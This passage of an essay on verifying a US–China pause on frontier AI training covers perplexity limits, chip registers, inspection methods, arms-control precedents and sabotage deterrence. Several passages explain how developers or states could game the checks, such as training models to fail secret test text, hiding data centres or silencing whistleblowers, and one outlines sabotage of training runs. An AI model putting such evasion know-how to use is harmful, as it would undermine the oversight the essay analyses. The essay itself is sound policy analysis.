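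OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on part of its own code and published the results. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" once the logarithm reaches about 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

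In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it describes the model straight after pretraining, before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that a limit on perplexity would push companies to rely even more on reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own.

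Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might struggle with subtler ones, and sometimes it would be unclear whether a company was cheating or had just found a different way to train.

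Even honest companies' perplexity figures aren't directly comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 1 in 100. The model that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 100, while the one that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a perplexity of 10. Measuring per character instead of per token would largely fix this.

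Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party ran it. But they suspect that companies could already build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models, in which case the limit would come too late to prevent what they fear most.

A third party acceptable to both Washington and Beijing would be hard to find. It would have to keep the test text secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on it, and run the test on unreleased models in both countries. Testing declared models also can't reveal undeclared ones, so a limit on capability would still need somebody to account for the chips. The measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, such as the share of a company's research done by AI and how the company divides its compute, could help define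 a pause on research, but again only if the evaluators can see all of the company's computers.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into several tasks. Each country would declare what its large computers had been doing. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work happened as described and that the resulting models met the agreed rules. They would also have to check that known data centres had done no undeclared work and that there were no hidden data centres.

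Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which might eventually do the whole job, and recommend using several at once.

| Method | How it works | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations privately | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other | Already familiar |
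| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange, to compare with the declared work | Needs development, but some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate how much computing took place and check that the declared work adds up to it | Needs development, but could fit existing chips |
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a record of what they have run | Some exist, but a state could probably get around them |

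In addition to the sensors, inspectors would re-run parts of a declared training run on computers that both sides trusted. If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments in its record, inspectors who re-ran 60 segments chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false one.

Companies would presumably keep serving customers during a pause on training, so inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts its monitoring with this distinction and relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder to draw, because a model spends much of that training producing answers, as it does for customers. If Kaplan is right that limits on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning,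 those limits would also make inspection harder.

Hidden chips are probably a bigger problem than misused ones. A register could track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and it should work fairly well because so few factories make them. Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to find. The MIRI team would look for them by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and short-notice inspections. At the team's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy 80,000 of them, over ten times as many as a six-month run of 10²⁶ operations requires. Servers contain other expensive parts, so the real number is lower, but if the charges are true, one smuggling operation moved enough chips for several such runs.

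A government that wanted to cheat on a pause would do so where it was least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared data centres but only 20% at hidden ones. The government would build a hidden one, so its chance of being caught would be 20%. That is too low to make pausing worthwhile in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold is one in three. Adding inspectors at declared sites wouldn't change this.

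The methods that rely on people are the most useful against a hidden site. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent one-in-four chance of exposing it in time, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 58%. They aren't fully independent, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Counting those two as one method lowers the chance to 44%, which is still enough to pass the threshold. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many Chinese or American engineers would report a secret project to a foreign inspector.

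The number of people who could report a secret AI project may also be shrinking. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowing's success depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project needs fewer human researchers, though it still needs people to build and run the data centre.

According to Baker and colleagues, how soon the technical methods will be ready depends partly on money, trial programmes and deliberate attempts to break the methods. It also depends on replacing chips. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has secure monitoring built in, monitored chips will provide 60% of capacity after one year and 84% after two. But the old chips will still have as much computing power as the whole world had when the change began, so someone would have to attach devices to them or destroy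 them.

Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford University's Martin School were also fairly optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They found that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. That is encouraging for a pause some years away. But unless the technical methods have improved a great deal since 2025, a pause that began in early 2027 would depend mainly on spies, informants and on-site inspectors.

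### Inspecting without giving away secrets

An inspector who can confirm what a chip is doing may also learn how to copy it. Baker and colleagues write that inspection could expose models, algorithms and users' data, among other things, and note that governments have historically insisted on methods that don't leak military secrets.

American companies already find it hard to be open with evaluators they invited themselves. McCandlish and Pachocki both acknowledged that publishing even a few figures about training helps their competitors. METR gave Anthropic the right to redact its October assessment but kept the right to say whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. This compromise is reasonable when readers trust METR, but it wouldn't satisfy Beijing, which would be asked to accept an American evaluator's conclusion about an American company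 without seeing most of the evidence.

Inspectors could use a device that reports a result without revealing the data behind it. In 2000 American scientists showed Russian colleagues equipment that could measure the plutonium in a sealed container and display only a green or a red light. The network taps that Baker and colleagues describe would work similarly, analysing a data centre's traffic confidentially and reporting only whether it matched the declared work. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had rigged the device to falsely report compliance or to pass secrets to the other side.

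It is especially hard for both countries to trust chips that monitor a pause when one of them designs most of the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed for Chinese customers. Nvidia denied that there were any. If the Chinese government suspected back doors in an ordinary American chip, it is unlikely to welcome an American chip built to monitor it. Baker and colleagues suggest using open designs and scanning finished chips to check that they match, but engineers still have to develop the scanning method.

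A register of data centres is sensitive too, because it doubles as a list of targets. Each country would have to weigh the reassurance of seeing the other's list against the danger of handing over its own.

### What arms control suggests

The conflict between inspection and secrecy shaped the nuclear test ban of 1963. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three, because it suspected the inspectors would be spies. The two governments left underground tests out of the treaty and banned the tests they could detect from outside each other's territory. Underground testing continued for decades, but the treaty stopped most of the radioactive fallout.

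The United States and the Soviet Union accepted far more verification under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Inspectors visited missile bases and lived year-round outside one factory in each country, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

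Inspectors have done worse where they could visit only the sites a government declared. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then gave the agency more power to look for undeclared sites. In 1992 the agency's laboratory analysis showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but this discovery didn't stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

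The Biological Weapons Convention shows most clearly how a ban without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many at supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

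In 2001 the United States rejected a draft plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspections would put commercial and defence secrets at risk without catching countries determined to cheat. AI companies could make much the same two objections to inspections to verify a pause.

For now, a very large training run can be checked in much the same way as a missile program, because it needs bulky equipment that inspectors can count and satellites can sometimes see. Research into better algorithms is harder to check, as biological weapons research is, because a small team can do it with ordinary equipment and the same work has innocent uses. The halt to AI research that Lifland wants would therefore be much harder to verify than a halt to the largest runs. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, training a dangerous model will also take less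 equipment and become harder to check, so a cap on training would be easiest to verify before that happens.

The Soviet case also supports Baker and colleagues' emphasis on people. But although the programme employed a huge number of people, it took about 17 years for the right person to leave.

### Penalties for cheating

When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. The United States and China can each veto sanctions against themselves, so they would have to punish each other directly for violating a pause. The United States can cut off chip exports to China, and China showed in 2025 that it could hurt foreign manufacturers by restricting exports of rare earths. But sanctions usually take months or years to have much effect, and a government that expected a decisive advantage from AI might accept them. If a treaty gave each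 side something valuable every month, such as chips for China, a violator would at least lose that benefit immediately.

The simplest penalty for breaking a pause is for the other side to start racing again. A government can do this without anyone's permission, and the threat is believable because an honest government would want to resume anyway. It works only if the honest side can still catch up, which may depend on what each country did during the pause. Larsen and colleagues warn about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better methods but don't use them. If a country improves its methods sixfold during a one-year pause, it will be able to do six times as much with the same compute when it breaks the agreement, and could then make several months' progress very quickly.

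Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced a similar problem. They wanted Iran to need about a year, rather than two or three months, to make enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. The equivalent period in AI may be the length of one training run. Limits on research would lengthen it by reducing the overhang, but inspectors would find those limits the hardest to check.

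The United States and China would also need other countries to observe the pause. The MIRI team expects that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest country would probably catch up with them within a couple of years. Pressure from the two largest economies would probably get most governments to comply, at least while training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips.

A different approach is to threaten sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and quietly corrupting a training run, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb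 the data centre. Each government would know this and so wouldn't try for dominance. The three think the great powers are already in this situation, and they want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

The appeal of this approach is that it requires no trust or signed agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect similar attacks, but they see them as a reason not to race, because the attacks could start a war. Both views assume that a government can tell when its rival is about to pull decisively ahead. AI lacks the clear trigger that a nuclear explosion provides for nuclear deterrence. It improves in steps, much of the progress happens in private, and an ordinary commercial training run may look the same from outside as a bid for dominance. A government might therefore attack too early out of nervousness,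 or be too cautious to attack at all.

Supporters of sabotage can point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war. But Iran replaced them and later built many more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear work into a secret programme that inspectors missed. Such attacks gain some time, but they give the victim a reason to hide and disperse its equipment, which would ruin any later attempt at verification. China and the United States could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran and Iraq could not.

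A verified pause can coexist with threats of sabotage, and the MIRI draft allows for military strikes as a last resort. While inspectors are working, each government has less reason to attack because it can see that the other isn't about to pull ahead. If one government expelled the inspectors, the other would still have an up-to-date list of its rival's data centres, and would strongly suspect that it had little time left to stop its rival from pulling ahead.
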